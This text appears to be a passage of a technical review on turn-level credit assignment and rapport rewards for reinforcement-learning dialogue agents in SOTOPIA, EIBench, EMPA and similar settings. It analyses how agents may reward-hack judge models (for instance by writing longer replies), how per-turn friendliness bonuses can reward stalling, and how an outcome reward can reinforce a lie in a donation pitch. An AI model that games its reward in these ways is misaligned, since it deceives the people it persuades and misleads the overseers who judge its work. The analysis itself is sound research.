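They train and test their agents in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which two language models play characters with private goals. One character may want to talk a friend into watching a comedy, or get a companion to share the only blanket on a cold camping trip. A judge model then scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and new knowledge run from 0 to 10. Relationship and material gain run from −5 to 5, because a conversation can damage a friendship or cost money. A character can only lose points for leaking secrets or breaking social rules, down to −10 on each. Unless noted otherwise, the scores below are for goal completion on SOTOPIA-hard, a set of 14 difficult scenarios with ten pairs of characters each. GPT-4o is the judge, and the partner is a model trained to imitate GPT-4o.

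To make training data, GPT-4o plays both characters in 100 scenarios. It then rereads each transcript together with one character's goal and rates how much each of that character's utterances contributed to the result. The instructions tell it to go by an utterance's effect, including how the other character responded, and to disregard the quality of the utterance itself. Yu and colleagues turn the ratings into weights between 0 and 1 and multiply each by the final score:

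reward for an utterance = final score × weight

These rewards can't guide training directly, because the judge needs to see how the conversation ends, and a newly written reply has no ending to show it. A reward model therefore learns to predict them from only the conversation so far and the utterance. Training minimises its squared error, which pulls each prediction towards an average. If similar questions about the partner's wishes earned 7.2 in one conversation and 1.6 in another, the model will predict about 4.4, so some of the luck in single conversations cancels out. The agent first learns to imitate GPT-4o's conversations. GRPO then trains it on groups of 16 candidate replies scored by the reward model.

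### Four ways to divide a score of 8

Yu and colleagues compared four schemes, including direct attribution, which multiplies the final score by each turn's weight. The table illustrates them with a conversation that had a final score of 8 and in which the agent spoke four times, with judge's weights of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.0. The last column shows how well agents did after training with each scheme.

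| Scheme | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Goal score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: everyone gets the full score | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5.61 |
| Singular: the most important turn gets it all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 6.64 |
| Scaled: shares add up to the final score | 0.64 | 2.88 | 1.28 | 3.2 | 6.74 |
| Direct: each weight times the final score | 1.6 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 8 | 7.21 |

Under the scaled scheme, a turn earns less credit when other turns are good too. If the agent had made a fifth remark with a weight of 1.0, the same turn 2 would have earned 2.06 instead of 2.88. Under the direct scheme, it would still have earned 7.2. The instructions for the singular scheme are to pick the utterance with the greatest impact, good or bad, so a blunder that almost ruined the conversation could receive all 8 points.

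Imitation without reinforcement learning scores 6.76, so only direct attribution improved on it. The singular and scaled agents are hard to tell apart from the imitator. Yu and colleagues report scores of 7.17 and 7.39 for the same kind of agent with the same partner in two comparisons, which suggests that differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

The uniform scheme's low score is surprising, because its reward model predicts the final result much as IterPO's does, and IterPO improved its agents. One difference is that IterPO collects new conversations in every round, whereas Yu and colleagues train the reward model once, on conversations between copies of GPT-4o. It is also not entirely clear which score the uniform agents learned from. In the main text, every utterance gets the full score, but in the appendix the score is divided by the number of utterances, which gives each one 2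 points in the example and favours utterances from short conversations. The result is therefore weak evidence against copying the final score to every utterance.

The ranking of the schemes also depends on how the reward model is used. In a second test, the imitating agent wrote several candidate replies and the reward model picked the best, with no further training of the agent. Scaled attribution came first with 7.20, ahead of singular (7.07), direct (6.97) and uniform (6.79).

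Another experiment gives better evidence for hindsight. Yu and colleagues had the judge label each utterance from the preceding conversation only, and otherwise trained in the same way. The resulting agent scored 6.69, no better than imitation. The corresponding agent with hindsight labels scored 7.81. (Both used a reward that includes relationship and knowledge as well as the goal.)

Knowing how a conversation ended does not show how it would have ended without a particular remark. Four people labelled the utterances in 20 dialogues. GPT-4o's labels correlated with theirs at 0.64 to 0.77, compared with 0.72 to 0.93 among the people. GPT-4o's labels are therefore similar to people's, but all of them may be wrong about what swayed the partner. SAVOIR, a related method, uses Shapley values, which average an utterance's contribution over different combinations of the other utterances.

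Multiplying each remark's weight by the conversation's score adds another error, because the score also depends on the partner. An excellent remark with a weight of 0.9 receives only 1.8 in a conversation that scored 2 because the partner was stubborn, while a middling remark with a weight of 0.4 receives 3.2 in a conversation that scored 8. The reward model can average this out only if its training data includes both stubborn and easygoing partners after similar openings.

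### Several scores at once, and what people made of them

The judge can attribute relationship and knowledge scores to single utterances in the same way. Yu and colleagues combine the three dimensions by rescaling each to between 0 and 1 and taking the unweighted average.

| What training rewards | Goal score | Relationship score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 |
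| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Knowledge | 6.93 | 2.56 |
| All three | 7.81 | 3.41 |

An agent rewarded only for the relationship reached its goals as well as one rewarded only for the goal. An agent rewarded for both did better than either.

The rescaling formula subtracts the smallest reward and divides by the range, but does not specify whether these come from a single conversation or from the whole data set. The choice affects what the agent learns. If the direct rewards are rescaled within the example conversation, 1.6, 7.2, 3.2 and 8 become 0, 0.875, 0.25 and 1. A final score of 2 would give the same numbers, because the final score cancels. The rescaled rewards would then reflect which turns mattered most, but not how well the conversation went.

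The choice of weights affected the goal score in Yu and colleagues' own results, although they write that it has little impact. Doubling the weight of one dimension lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30. These weights stay the same throughout a conversation, whereas other methods vary them from stage to stage. The combined reward omits secrets, and the agent became worse at keeping them, scoring −0.61 over all 90 scenarios, compared with −0.09 for the imitating agent.

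Four annotators from the research team rated 28 conversations per method without knowing which agent had taken part. Two annotators rated each conversation. The comparison included Sotopia-π, an earlier method that combines imitation with further training on the agent's own better conversations.

| Agent | GPT-4o's goal score | People's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Rewarded for the goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
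| Rewarded for goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Human raters score the goal-only agent 0.39 points higher than Sotopia-π, and GPT-4o scores it 0.37 points higher. The agent trained with the combined reward gains another 0.60 points from GPT-4o but only 0.09 from human raters. With 28 conversations per method, even the 0.39-point difference in human ratings may be due to chance, so the human ratings offer hardly any support for the combined reward.

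Yu and colleagues argue that their agent is not reward hacking, because four other judge models also scored it 0.56 to 0.90 points higher than the goal-only agent. This makes it unlikely that the agent is only exploiting GPT-4o's particular preferences, but it could still be exploiting preferences that judge models share. The agent trained on the combined reward averaged 77 words per utterance, compared with 52 for the goal-only agent and 37 for the imitator, and longer replies may raise judge models' scores more than people's.

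They also tested the agents with five different partners. The combined agent beat the imitator with all five, but by only 0.17 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With DeepSeek-V3, the goal-only agent did worse than the imitator (5.57 against 6.00).

### Credit from a simulated user's mood

A judge that reads a transcript has to infer how each remark affected the other party, but a simulator playing that party can report the change after every reply. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses such reports for training. The benchmark has 2,222 scenarios in which an agent comforts a distressed user, holds a boundary under pressure, repairs trust after its own mistake or gets to know someone new. The simulator, a language model called Qwen3-Max, writes the user's replies and keeps two scores between 0 and 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the relationship with the agent.

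The outcome reward depends on the final state. Every scenario defines a starting state worth 0, a realistic success worth +1 and a clear failure worth −1. If negative emotion starts at 80 and the success level is 30, an agent that ends the conversation at 55 has come halfway and earns 0.5 on this axis. The outcome reward is the average over both axes, and the published scores are this average multiplied by 100.

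During training, each turn also has a process reward:

process reward = ½ × (fall in negative emotion / 100) + ½ × (rise in relationship / 100)

A reply that lowers negative emotion by 10 points and improves the relationship by 6 earns 0.08. The simulator already produces these numbers, so nobody has to run a second judge.

Let A be the credit that GRPO gives to every turn in a conversation. Zhu and colleagues add the process reward after centring it, which means subtracting the conversation's own average:

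credit for a turn = A + 15 × (process reward − average process reward in this conversation)

In a conversation with A = 0.5, three turns have process rewards of 0.08, −0.04 and 0.02, which average 0.02. The turns receive credits of 1.4, −0.4 and 0.5, so training discourages the second reply even though the conversation as a whole went well.

Centring keeps the extra terms from changing a conversation's average credit. Without it, if a conversation ended worse than the others (A = −0.2) but the user's mood improved by an average of 0.03 per turn, the extra terms would add an average of 0.45 to the credit for each turn. The average credit would then be 0.25, and training would reinforce a below-average conversation. This would happen often once the agent had become fairly good, because the user's mood would improve in most conversations.

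The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 rose from −22.4 to +22.4 with this method. The parts of the method contributed as follows:

| Training | Average | Rapport | Boundaries | Repair | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −22.4 | +14.6 | −21.4 | −35.9 | −43.3 |
| Outcome reward only | −4.9 | +22.6 | −16.0 | −14.1 | −6.2 |
| With process reward, not centred | +10.0 | +14.2 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +23.6 |
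| With centred process reward | +22.4 | +37.8 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +43.5 |

Rewarding the outcome alone produced a good part of the gain, and turn-level credit added more. The weight also matters, since performance fell again when it was raised from 15 to 20.

The strength of this evidence depends on the simulator, because the same model plays the user and reports how the user feels. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wasn't used in training, simulated the user, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored +16.6, far above its starting point of −23.7. With the training simulator, the trained 32-billion-parameter model scored +28.7 and beat all 15 off-the-shelf models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored +18.9 and trailed seven of them. Rankings of those 15 models from more than 4,000 human comparisons roughly matched Qwen3-Max's (a rank correlation of 0.82). This agreement supports using the simulator to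 measure off-the-shelf models, but it doesn't show that people would prefer a model trained on the simulator's scores.

The method also has trouble with turns whose benefits come later. Suppose the agent has broken a promise. It first admits this, which raises the user's negative emotion by 10 points and earns a process reward of −0.05. It then offers a remedy, which lowers negative emotion by 20 and improves the relationship by 10, for a process reward of 0.15. The average is 0.05, so the centred rewards are −0.10 and +0.10. If the conversation's outcome was well above those of the others, with A = 1, the admission receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and the remedy 2.5. Training discourages the admission even if the remedy would have failed without it. A better remedy would lower the admission's centred reward further, because it would raise the average subtracted from both turns. The outcome term raises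 the admission's credit, but it raises the remedy's by the same amount.

### Adding what comes later

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, give each turn credit for its immediate effect and for the effects that follow. They train agents for emotional support in EMPA, an environment that describes a simulated user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, for being understood, being comforted and being encouraged to act. At the origin, all needs are met. A judge model moves the point after each reply, and the reward for the turn is the resulting fall in distance:

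r = √(x² + y² + z²) before the reply − √(x² + y² + z²) after it

Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, so an agent can't raise the total by upsetting the user and then comforting them. Scoring each turn by the remaining distance worked less well, because the user would still be close to the origin after a poor reply late in a good conversation.

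For the long-range part, Zhang and colleagues compute each turn's return with a discount factor of 0.95. They sample four conversations for each scenario and compare returns only between turns with the same number, because returns differ systematically between early and late turns. Immediate rewards show no such trend, so they compare those across all turns of the four conversations. In both cases, they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, and the final credit is

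credit = α × long-range part + (1 − α) × immediate part

with α = 0.5.

In the broken promise example, suppose the user starts at a distance of 10, the admission increases it to 11 and the remedy reduces it to 7. The admission has an immediate reward of −1 and a return of −1 + 0.95 × 4 = 2.8. If returns at this turn have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the long-range part is (2.8 − 1.0) / 1.2 = +1.5. If immediate rewards have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the immediate part is (−1 − 1) / 2 = −1. The admission's credit is 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = +0.25, so training reinforces it slightly even though its immediate reward is negative.

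The main experiment compared methods that used the same turn-by-turn rewards in different ways. GRPO and one version of REINFORCE++, a related algorithm, received only the total for each conversation. The other version of REINFORCE++ used the immediate reward of each turn. The table gives the EMPA score.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | REINFORCE++, totals | REINFORCE++, turns | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
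| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Splitting the total reward across turns helped all four models, and MICA did better still. The scores are averages over three training runs. The test used Gemini 2.5 Pro as both the simulated user and the judge, whereas training used a Qwen model. This makes the test fairer than one that reuses the training simulator, but it had only 30 cases and no human participants.

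Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored higher when MICA combined the immediate and long-range parts than when it used either alone. Qwen3-8B scored 41.5 with the mixture, 38.5 with only the immediate part, and 36.1 with only the long-range part. For Qwen2.5-7B, the long-range part alone did better than the immediate part alone (54.5 against 50.8), and the mixture was again best at 58.2.

Raising α from 0 to 1 also increased the average conversation length from 26.9 to 32.3 turns. Conversations that passed the test and those that failed both got longer. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign of sustained support. But the number of cases passed was highest at α = 0.5, with 9.0 out of 30, compared with 8.0 at α = 0 and 8.4 at α = 1.

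Comparing turns that have the same number is rough. By turn 8, one user may have calmed down while another is furious, which brings back the noise that a group average adds in GRPO. If only one of the four conversations reaches turn 20, its return there equals the average, so the long-range credit is zero. MICA also needs a score after every reply, which Zhang and colleagues name as its main limitation. This takes a lot of computation even in simulation, where the judge took about half an hour on eight high-end processors to score the conversations for one training step of the smaller models.

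### Turn rewards from a preference between conversations

*Online Process Reward Learning* (2025) does without such scores. It only needs to know which of two conversations had the better result. A second language model learns to give the better conversation a higher probability than the current policy does, and the worse one a lower probability. The reward for a turn is

β × log(probability under the second model / probability under the current policy)

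where β sets the scale. If the second model is twice as likely as the policy to ask about the partner's wishes at this point, the question earns 0.69β. If it is half as likely to issue an ultimatum, the ultimatum earns −0.69β. Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio for the whole text. The second model learns from those totals by the Bradley-Terry rule. The agent then learns from the turn rewards together with ordinary credit for the result.

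Comparing two conversations constrains only the difference between their totals. Over many comparisons, credit goes to the moves that appear more often in the better conversations than in the worse ones. The admission of the broken promise could earn credit this way even though it makes the user angrier at first. But with few conversations, a harmless phrase that happened to occur in the better ones also earns credit. The method's tests included a simulated shopping site, a box-pushing puzzle and SOTOPIA.

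### Correcting the credit and leaving the reward alone

All these methods add a turn-level signal to the reward or to the credit. In *C³*, Jian, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared the two options using the same signal. They trained agents to answer questions with a search tool and used simple rules to detect two kinds of bad behaviour, invalid tool calls and repeated searches. During ordinary PPO training, 29 percent of the tokens (word fragments) in the flagged passages received positive credit, so training was reinforcing some of the bad behaviour.

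The obvious remedy is a penalty in the reward. But PPO credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so a penalty for a repeated search can also count against earlier actions, including a sensible first search. C³ first computes the credit from the unchanged reward. If a flagged passage has positive credit, C³ reverses it:

new credit = −(confidence × severity × old credit)

Confidence is the average probability that the agent gave to the words of the action. Severity is 1 for an invalid call or an exact repetition and 0.5 for a near repetition. A near repetition with a credit of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.8 ends up with −0.24. Credit that was already negative does not change, nor does the credit of any other passage.

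PPO answered an average of 47.79 percent of questions correctly across seven question sets. The average was 47.10 percent when the signals were added to the reward as a penalty, and 50.20 percent with C³. The penalty helped on some question sets and hurt on others. It also failed to reduce repeated searches, which occurred on 0.474 percent of questions, about three times the rate with plain PPO (0.159 percent). With C³, the rate was 0.064 percent.

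The gain in accuracy should be treated with some caution. About two thirds of it comes from a single question set, on which PPO fell from 64.1 to 56.4 percent during training while C³ rose to 67.9. The reported error margins reflect repeated sampling of answers, not repeated training runs. Repetitions were also so rare in the final test that avoiding them cannot by itself explain an improvement of 2.41 points. The result also depends on how confidence is measured. When Jian and colleagues measured it separately for each token, accuracy fell to 45.21 percent, below that of training on the outcome alone. C³ still helped in other settings. It raised the average from 48.37 to 49.23 percent with a relative of GRPO, and the best success rate on a simulated shopping site from 67.4 to 70.8 percent with PPO.

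In the donation example, such a correction could target the false claim about volunteering. If the person donates, the reward is 1 and the group average is 0.50, then every turn receives a credit of 0.50. Deducting 0.40 from the reward lowers the credit to 0.10 for every turn. The honest remarks lose as much as the lie, and training on this conversation still reinforces the lie slightly, although over many conversations the deduction does make lying the worse choice. With C³ and a confidence of 0.8, the lie receives −0.40 and the honest remarks keep their 0.50.

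A flagged remark therefore never receives positive credit, however much it contributes to the result. If the detector flags a useful remark by mistake, the agent learns to avoid it. Such mistakes are easier to make in conversation than in search. Repeating an identical search is redundant, but asking a donor twice whether five dollars is the right amount may be a sensible check.

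## What changes when rapport itself is rewarded?

In the donation example, small talk earns reward only because it leads more people to donate. A designer can also reward rapport itself, meaning the other party's warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate, as measured by a questionnaire or a judge model. This can help when donations are too rare to learn from, or when the designer cares how people feel afterwards. It also rewards the agent for being friendly when friendliness does nothing for the goal. Pursuing rapport does not always serve the goal, but it did in SOTOPIA, where Yu and colleagues' agent reached its goals equally well whether they rewarded only the relationship or only the goal.

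### An estate agent that makes small talk

Researchers built rapport into dialogue agents long before language models. Bickmore and Cassell (2001), in *Relational Agents*, describe REA, a life-sized animated estate agent that interviews people about the home they want. They wrote its planner by hand, so REA learned nothing from its results. The planner keeps a score for REA's closeness to the user, and REA can raise a topic only when the score is high enough for that topic. In a sample dialogue, REA complains about the microphone and chats about a meeting before asking where the user would like to live. Just before asking what the user can afford, it remarks that Boston has become more expensive, which both raises closeness and moves the topic towards money. If the designers turn down the weight on closeness, REA skips the small talk and asks about money in its second question.

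For many of its small-talk remarks, REA registers that the user answered but ignores what they said. Closeness therefore rises with the amount of small talk, whether or not the user enjoys it.

To test whether small talk builds trust, Bickmore and Cassell had 18 people, mostly students, look for an apartment with REA. A hidden operator ran it from a script that either included small talk or kept to business. Extroverts trusted REA more when it made small talk, about as much as introverts did with or without it. People who rarely took the initiative felt more engaged when REA kept to business. REA also offered everyone an apartment for 50 percent more than they had said they could afford and called the price negotiable. Small talk had no significant effect on how much they were willing to pay.

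A larger experiment weakened even the result for extroverts. In *Social Dialogue with Embodied Conversational Agents*, Bickmore and Cassell tested 58 people, some with REA on a screen and some with only its voice on the telephone. On the telephone, small talk had essentially no effect on trust for either group. On the screen, extroverts again trusted REA more with small talk, but mainly because they had unusually little trust in the version without it. Introverts trusted that version unusually highly. It often looked away, which may have made it seem introverted. Bickmore and Cassell concluded that their earlier finding needed revision, because people may have been trusting an agent that resembled them. Introverts also liked REA more without small talk.

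A bonus for small talk would reward the agent equally whether or not the user wanted to build rapport. Pecune, Marsella and Jain (2020), in *A framework to co-optimize task and social dialogue policies using Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reward rapport according to what the user wanted. They first had a rule-based agent talk to simulated users, only some of whom wanted to build rapport. Crowd workers supplied the wording, and each conversation received a single rapport score. Rapport was higher when both parties tried to build it or when neither did. They used this finding to design a social reward and trained an agent with a mixture of supervised and reinforcement learning. An agent that took the user's conversational goals into account did better than one that did not.

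Both agents in that comparison learned from simulated users. *Learning Conversational Systems that Interleave Task and Non-Task Content* (Yu, Black and Rudnicky, 2017) describes an experiment with real users, in which a trained agent promoted films and could switch to everyday conversation when the promotion stalled. It completed its task more often than an agent that talked only about the task, and people found it more engaging. Its training reward was for coherent long conversations, so the experiment is better evidence for mixing in small talk than for rewarding rapport.

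### Six scores for every turn

The agents that Wang and colleagues used to compare PPO and GRPO earn a reward after every turn, and part of it is for rapport. A judge model scores each utterance on six dimensions:

| Dimension | What the utterance should do |
|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Move the agent towards its own goal |
| Strategic positioning | Use a suitable tactic, such as holding firm, making an offer or asking for information |
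| Relational attunement | Handle the other party's feelings and dignity with tact |
| Persona consistency | Fit the character the agent is playing |
| Contextual coherence | Follow from what both have said, without contradiction or repetition |
| Turn quality | Be short and natural, without stalling or ending the conversation too early |

For each dimension, the judge writes two to four criteria for the particular turn and decides whether the utterance passes each one. When the donation agent asks for money, for instance, one criterion might be whether it names an amount the person could afford. An utterance that passes three of four criteria scores 0.75 on that dimension. Wang and colleagues argue that yes-or-no decisions are more stable than abstract ratings. In an audit of 497 turns, the scores had a correlation of 0.816 with the average ratings of three people. One weakness is that the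 judge writes the criteria after seeing the utterance, so it can write ones that the utterance happens to meet.

The process score is a weighted average of the six dimensions. The judge infers from the conversation whether it is in an early, middle or late stage and adjusts the weights. Early on, coherence, persona and rapport count for more. In the middle, the goal and the tactics do, and towards the end the weights balance closing the conversation against preserving the relationship. No weight may exceed 0.5. The reward is then:

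reward for a turn = 0.3 × process score

reward for the last turn = 0.3 × process score + 1 × outcome score

In one comparison, Wang and colleagues used a simpler schedule with hand-set weights, which makes the effect of changing the weights easy to see. A friendly remark might fail every criterion for the goal and for tactics but pass all the others, while a blunt request might fail only the criteria for relational attunement.

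| Stage | Weight on goal and tactics | Weight on relational attunement | Process score of the friendly remark | Process score of the blunt request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Late | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The reward thus reflects the designer's theory of how a good conversation develops. In the donation example, the agent learned on its own that small talk should come first, whereas here the designer has already decided that.

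### What the reward for rapport added

The main test, SOTOPIA-π, has 259 scenarios that the agents did not see in training. A second judge model counts a goal as achieved only if it can find a passage in which the partner clearly agrees, so a reply like "that sounds nice" is not enough. It also rates the change in the partner's opinion of the agent on a scale from −1 to +1. The table shows averages over four partner models for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B.

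| Agent | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.3% | 0.311 |
| Imitation of GPT-4o | 47.4% | 0.292 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | 48.6% | 0.260 |
| SocialRL | 52.3% | 0.358 |

Wang and colleagues tried five training methods on this model, and only their own raised both numbers. That method also raised both for agents based on three other small models. GPT-5.5 without special training still scored much higher, with 69.0 percent and 0.388.

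The researchers removed one part of the reward at a time to find out which parts mattered, and tested the resulting agents with GPT-5.5 as the conversation partner.

| Training reward | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Outcome only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Outcome and all six dimensions | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| … without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
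| … without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| … without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| … without persona consistency | 62.0% | 0.456 |
| … without contextual coherence | 62.6% | 0.472 |
| … without turn quality | 63.1% | 0.481 |

The agent trained without the reward for relational attunement achieved 9.3 percentage points more of its goals than the untrained model, but its partners ended up liking it less than they liked the untrained model. So training for the goal did not also produce goodwill, and some of the gain came from sacrificing it. In this experiment, adding the reward for relational attunement mostly improved rapport. Partners liked the resulting agent more than the untrained model, but the share of goals achieved rose by only 1.5 points, and with 259 scenarios the standard error of a single success rate can be as large as 3 points.

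The agent learned almost nothing from the outcome reward alone, whereas a reward at the end was enough in the negotiation games of Jiang and colleagues. The training algorithm mattered as much as the reward, and nearly the whole gain depended on using PPO. When trained with the full reward but with GRPO instead of PPO, the agent achieved 53.4 percent of its goals, and its relationship score was 0.436, lower than before training.

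Wang and colleagues also compared ways of setting the weights:

| Weights | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all six dimensions | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| One constant set, found by search | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| Set by hand for each stage | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| Chosen by the judge at each turn | 63.3% | 0.516 |

Wang and colleagues describe the first three as fixed, but the hand-set weights change from stage to stage and favour rapport early. Those weights did no better on goals than the best constant set, although their relationship score was a little higher. The comparison therefore gives little support to the idea that rapport should come first. The judge's weights may have done better because they fit the particular situation, or because they are meant to allow for closure at the end, where the hand-set weights prioritise the goal. The margins are also small, and the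 reported error ranges come from repeating the evaluation, not the training.

One sample scenario shows what the reward can favour. A character called Ethan wants his friend Benjamin to play faster at a board game without offending him. The untrained agent, playing Ethan, tells Benjamin to take his time. Benjamin then sets himself a one-minute limit, and Ethan agrees. The trained agent proposes "a quick timer for your next turn", Benjamin suggests ninety seconds, and Ethan accepts. Benjamin later asks Ethan to nudge him if he slows down again. The relationship improves by 0.6 in both conversations, but the goal score is 0 for the untrained agent and 1 for the trained one.

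Both conversations end with a time limit, and the one that failed has the stricter limit. The scores differ because Ethan's goal was to raise the problem and propose a solution himself, so his goal score depends on how the conversation reached its outcome. The case is weaker evidence of a learned strategy than it looks, because Benjamin opened the second conversation by inviting Ethan to call a timer, and the untrained agent never received that invitation.

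The results on SOTOPIA-hard need some care too. With GPT-5.5 as the partner, Wang and colleagues highlight a SocialRL agent with a goal score of 5.94, compared with 5.11 for imitation. Its relationship score was only 0.26, compared with 2.30 for imitation (their table has 2.20). It seems to have pushed for its goals at the expense of the relationship, but the two agents started from different models. The SocialRL agent was based on Qwen3-8B and the imitating agent on Qwen2.5-7B. The fair comparison is with the same model before training:

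| Model | Goal, before → after | Relationship, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.18 → 5.54 | 2.49 → 2.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 → 5.94 | −0.07 → 0.26 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 6.71 → 6.77 | 1.99 → 2.38 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.05 → 6.22 | −0.12 → 0.39 |

Qwen3-8B was already harsh with its partners before training. SocialRL made both it and Gemma slightly more likeable but less successful at their goals. Only Qwen2.5-7B improved its goal score while losing goodwill. Averaged over all four partners, the goal scores of all four models rose, so the drops in goal score may be specific to conversations with GPT-5.5. They may also be due to chance, since there were only 14 scenarios.

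### A bonus for every friendly turn

The donation example shows a side effect of rewarding rapport turn by turn. Suppose the trainer adds a bonus of 0.1 for each turn of small talk. A conversation lasts at most ten turns and ends once the agent has asked for a donation. As before, the chance of a donation is 0.50 after one or more turns of small talk. We ignore discounting for now.

An agent that asks for a donation after one turn of small talk earns 0.1 for the small talk and 0.5 for the donation, or 0.6 in total. An agent that chats for nine turns and asks in the tenth earns 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. The charity receives the same amount from both, but training favours the slower one. Even an agent that chats for all ten turns and never asks earns 1.0, more than the agent that asks early and brings in money.

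Making the bonus smaller does not solve the problem. Without discounting, asking last still earns more with a bonus of only 0.01, at 0.59 compared with 0.51. Discounting helps only if the bonus is small enough. With γ = 0.9, one more turn of small talk delays an expected reward of 0.5 and reduces its value by 0.05, so the agent still gains from the delay if the bonus is above 0.05. The risk that an impatient person hangs up would also discourage small talk, but with a bonus of 0.1, the agent would accept a risk of up to 20 percent during the extra turn, and a simulated partner may never hang up.

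SocialRL's process score has the same form, because every turn earns one and it is never negative. A conversation may end as soon as the agent reaches its goal, and the agent then earns no more process scores. Suppose the agent is sure to reach its goal either now or one turn later, with an utterance that passes every criterion and so earns 0.3 for process plus 1 for the goal, or 1.3. Wang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, so waiting a turn reduces this reward by 5 percent, or 0.065. Waiting increases the total reward if the extra turn earns more than 0.065, which requires a process score above about 0.22. The friendly remark in the earlier table scores 0.45 even with the late weights, and would still score 0.35 if it also failed every criterion for turn quality, including those against stalling.

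This calculation concerns only the reward and does not show that the trained agents stall. Delay is risky when the partner may change their mind, and the judge can choose weights that penalize delay more. Wang and colleagues report that conversations typically last 10 to 20 turns but do not compare conversation length before and after training. Averaging the process scores over the conversation, as SeekJudge does, would avoid the problem.

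### Paying for changes in rapport

Another solution is to reward changes in rapport and then subtract the total of those rewards at the end. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general principle in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning, and asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

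In their method, the designer first assigns a number to every state. This number is called the potential and written Φ (phi). For a dialogue agent, Φ could be a judge model's rating of the rapport so far. The added reward for a turn is the discounted change in this rating:

shaping reward = γ × Φ(after the turn) − Φ(before the turn)

Write Φ₀ for the rating at the start and Φ₁, Φ₂ and Φ₃ for the ratings after each of three turns. The return discounts the second shaping reward by γ and the third by γ², so together they add

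(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Φ₁ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, both times multiplied by γ, so it cancels. Φ₂ cancels in the same way. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In a conversation of any length, only the first and final ratings remain.

If we set the rating to zero whenever a conversation ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ₀, which is fixed before the agent says anything. From any later point in the conversation, the remaining shaping rewards add up to minus the current rating. Shaping therefore lowers the total future reward for every possible next utterance by the same amount, so it doesn't change which one is best.

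To compare this with the bonus, let Φ be 0.1 for each turn of small talk so far, and ignore discounting again. The agent that asks after one turn earns 0.1 for the small talk. It loses that 0.1 when it asks, because Φ falls to zero, which leaves the expected donation of 0.5. The agent that chats for nine turns earns 0.9 and loses all of it when it asks, so it is also left with 0.5.

| Plan | Bonus of 0.1 per turn | Shaping, rating set to zero at the end | Shaping, final rating kept |
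|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at once | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| One turn of small talk, then ask | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Nine turns of small talk, then ask | 1.40 | 0.50 | 1.40 |
| Ten turns of small talk, never ask | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

With shaping, the two plans that include both small talk and a request are tied, as they would be with no reward for rapport. Discounting breaks the tie in favour of asking early, as in the original example.

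The rating has to be reset to zero however the conversation ends. If a programmer resets it after a request but not when the turn limit runs out, an agent that never makes a request keeps its rating of 1.0, and training will favour it over every agent that makes one.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that an added reward without this form may lead to a worse policy unless one can assume something about the environment. They trace some well-known failures of reward shaping to such additions. Other bonuses can still be harmless. In the donation example with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.02 per turn leaves the best plan unchanged, but confirming this requires knowing the chances of a donation. (Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number is also safe.) *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later extended the result and described all the changes to a reward that preserve the best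 policies for a given task.

If shaping cannot change the best policy, it can only help by speeding up learning, and how much it helps depends on how well Φ forecasts success. Suppose Φ is the chance of a donation if the agent does everything right from here on. It is 0.50 at the start, 0.50 after small talk and zero at the end. Opening with small talk then earns 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and asking at once earns 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 on average. Even training on the immediate reward alone would teach the agent to open with small talk. A rapport rating works less well the less accurately it predicts who will donate. For the introverts who preferred REA to keep to business, rapport after small talk might be a poor predictor of success.

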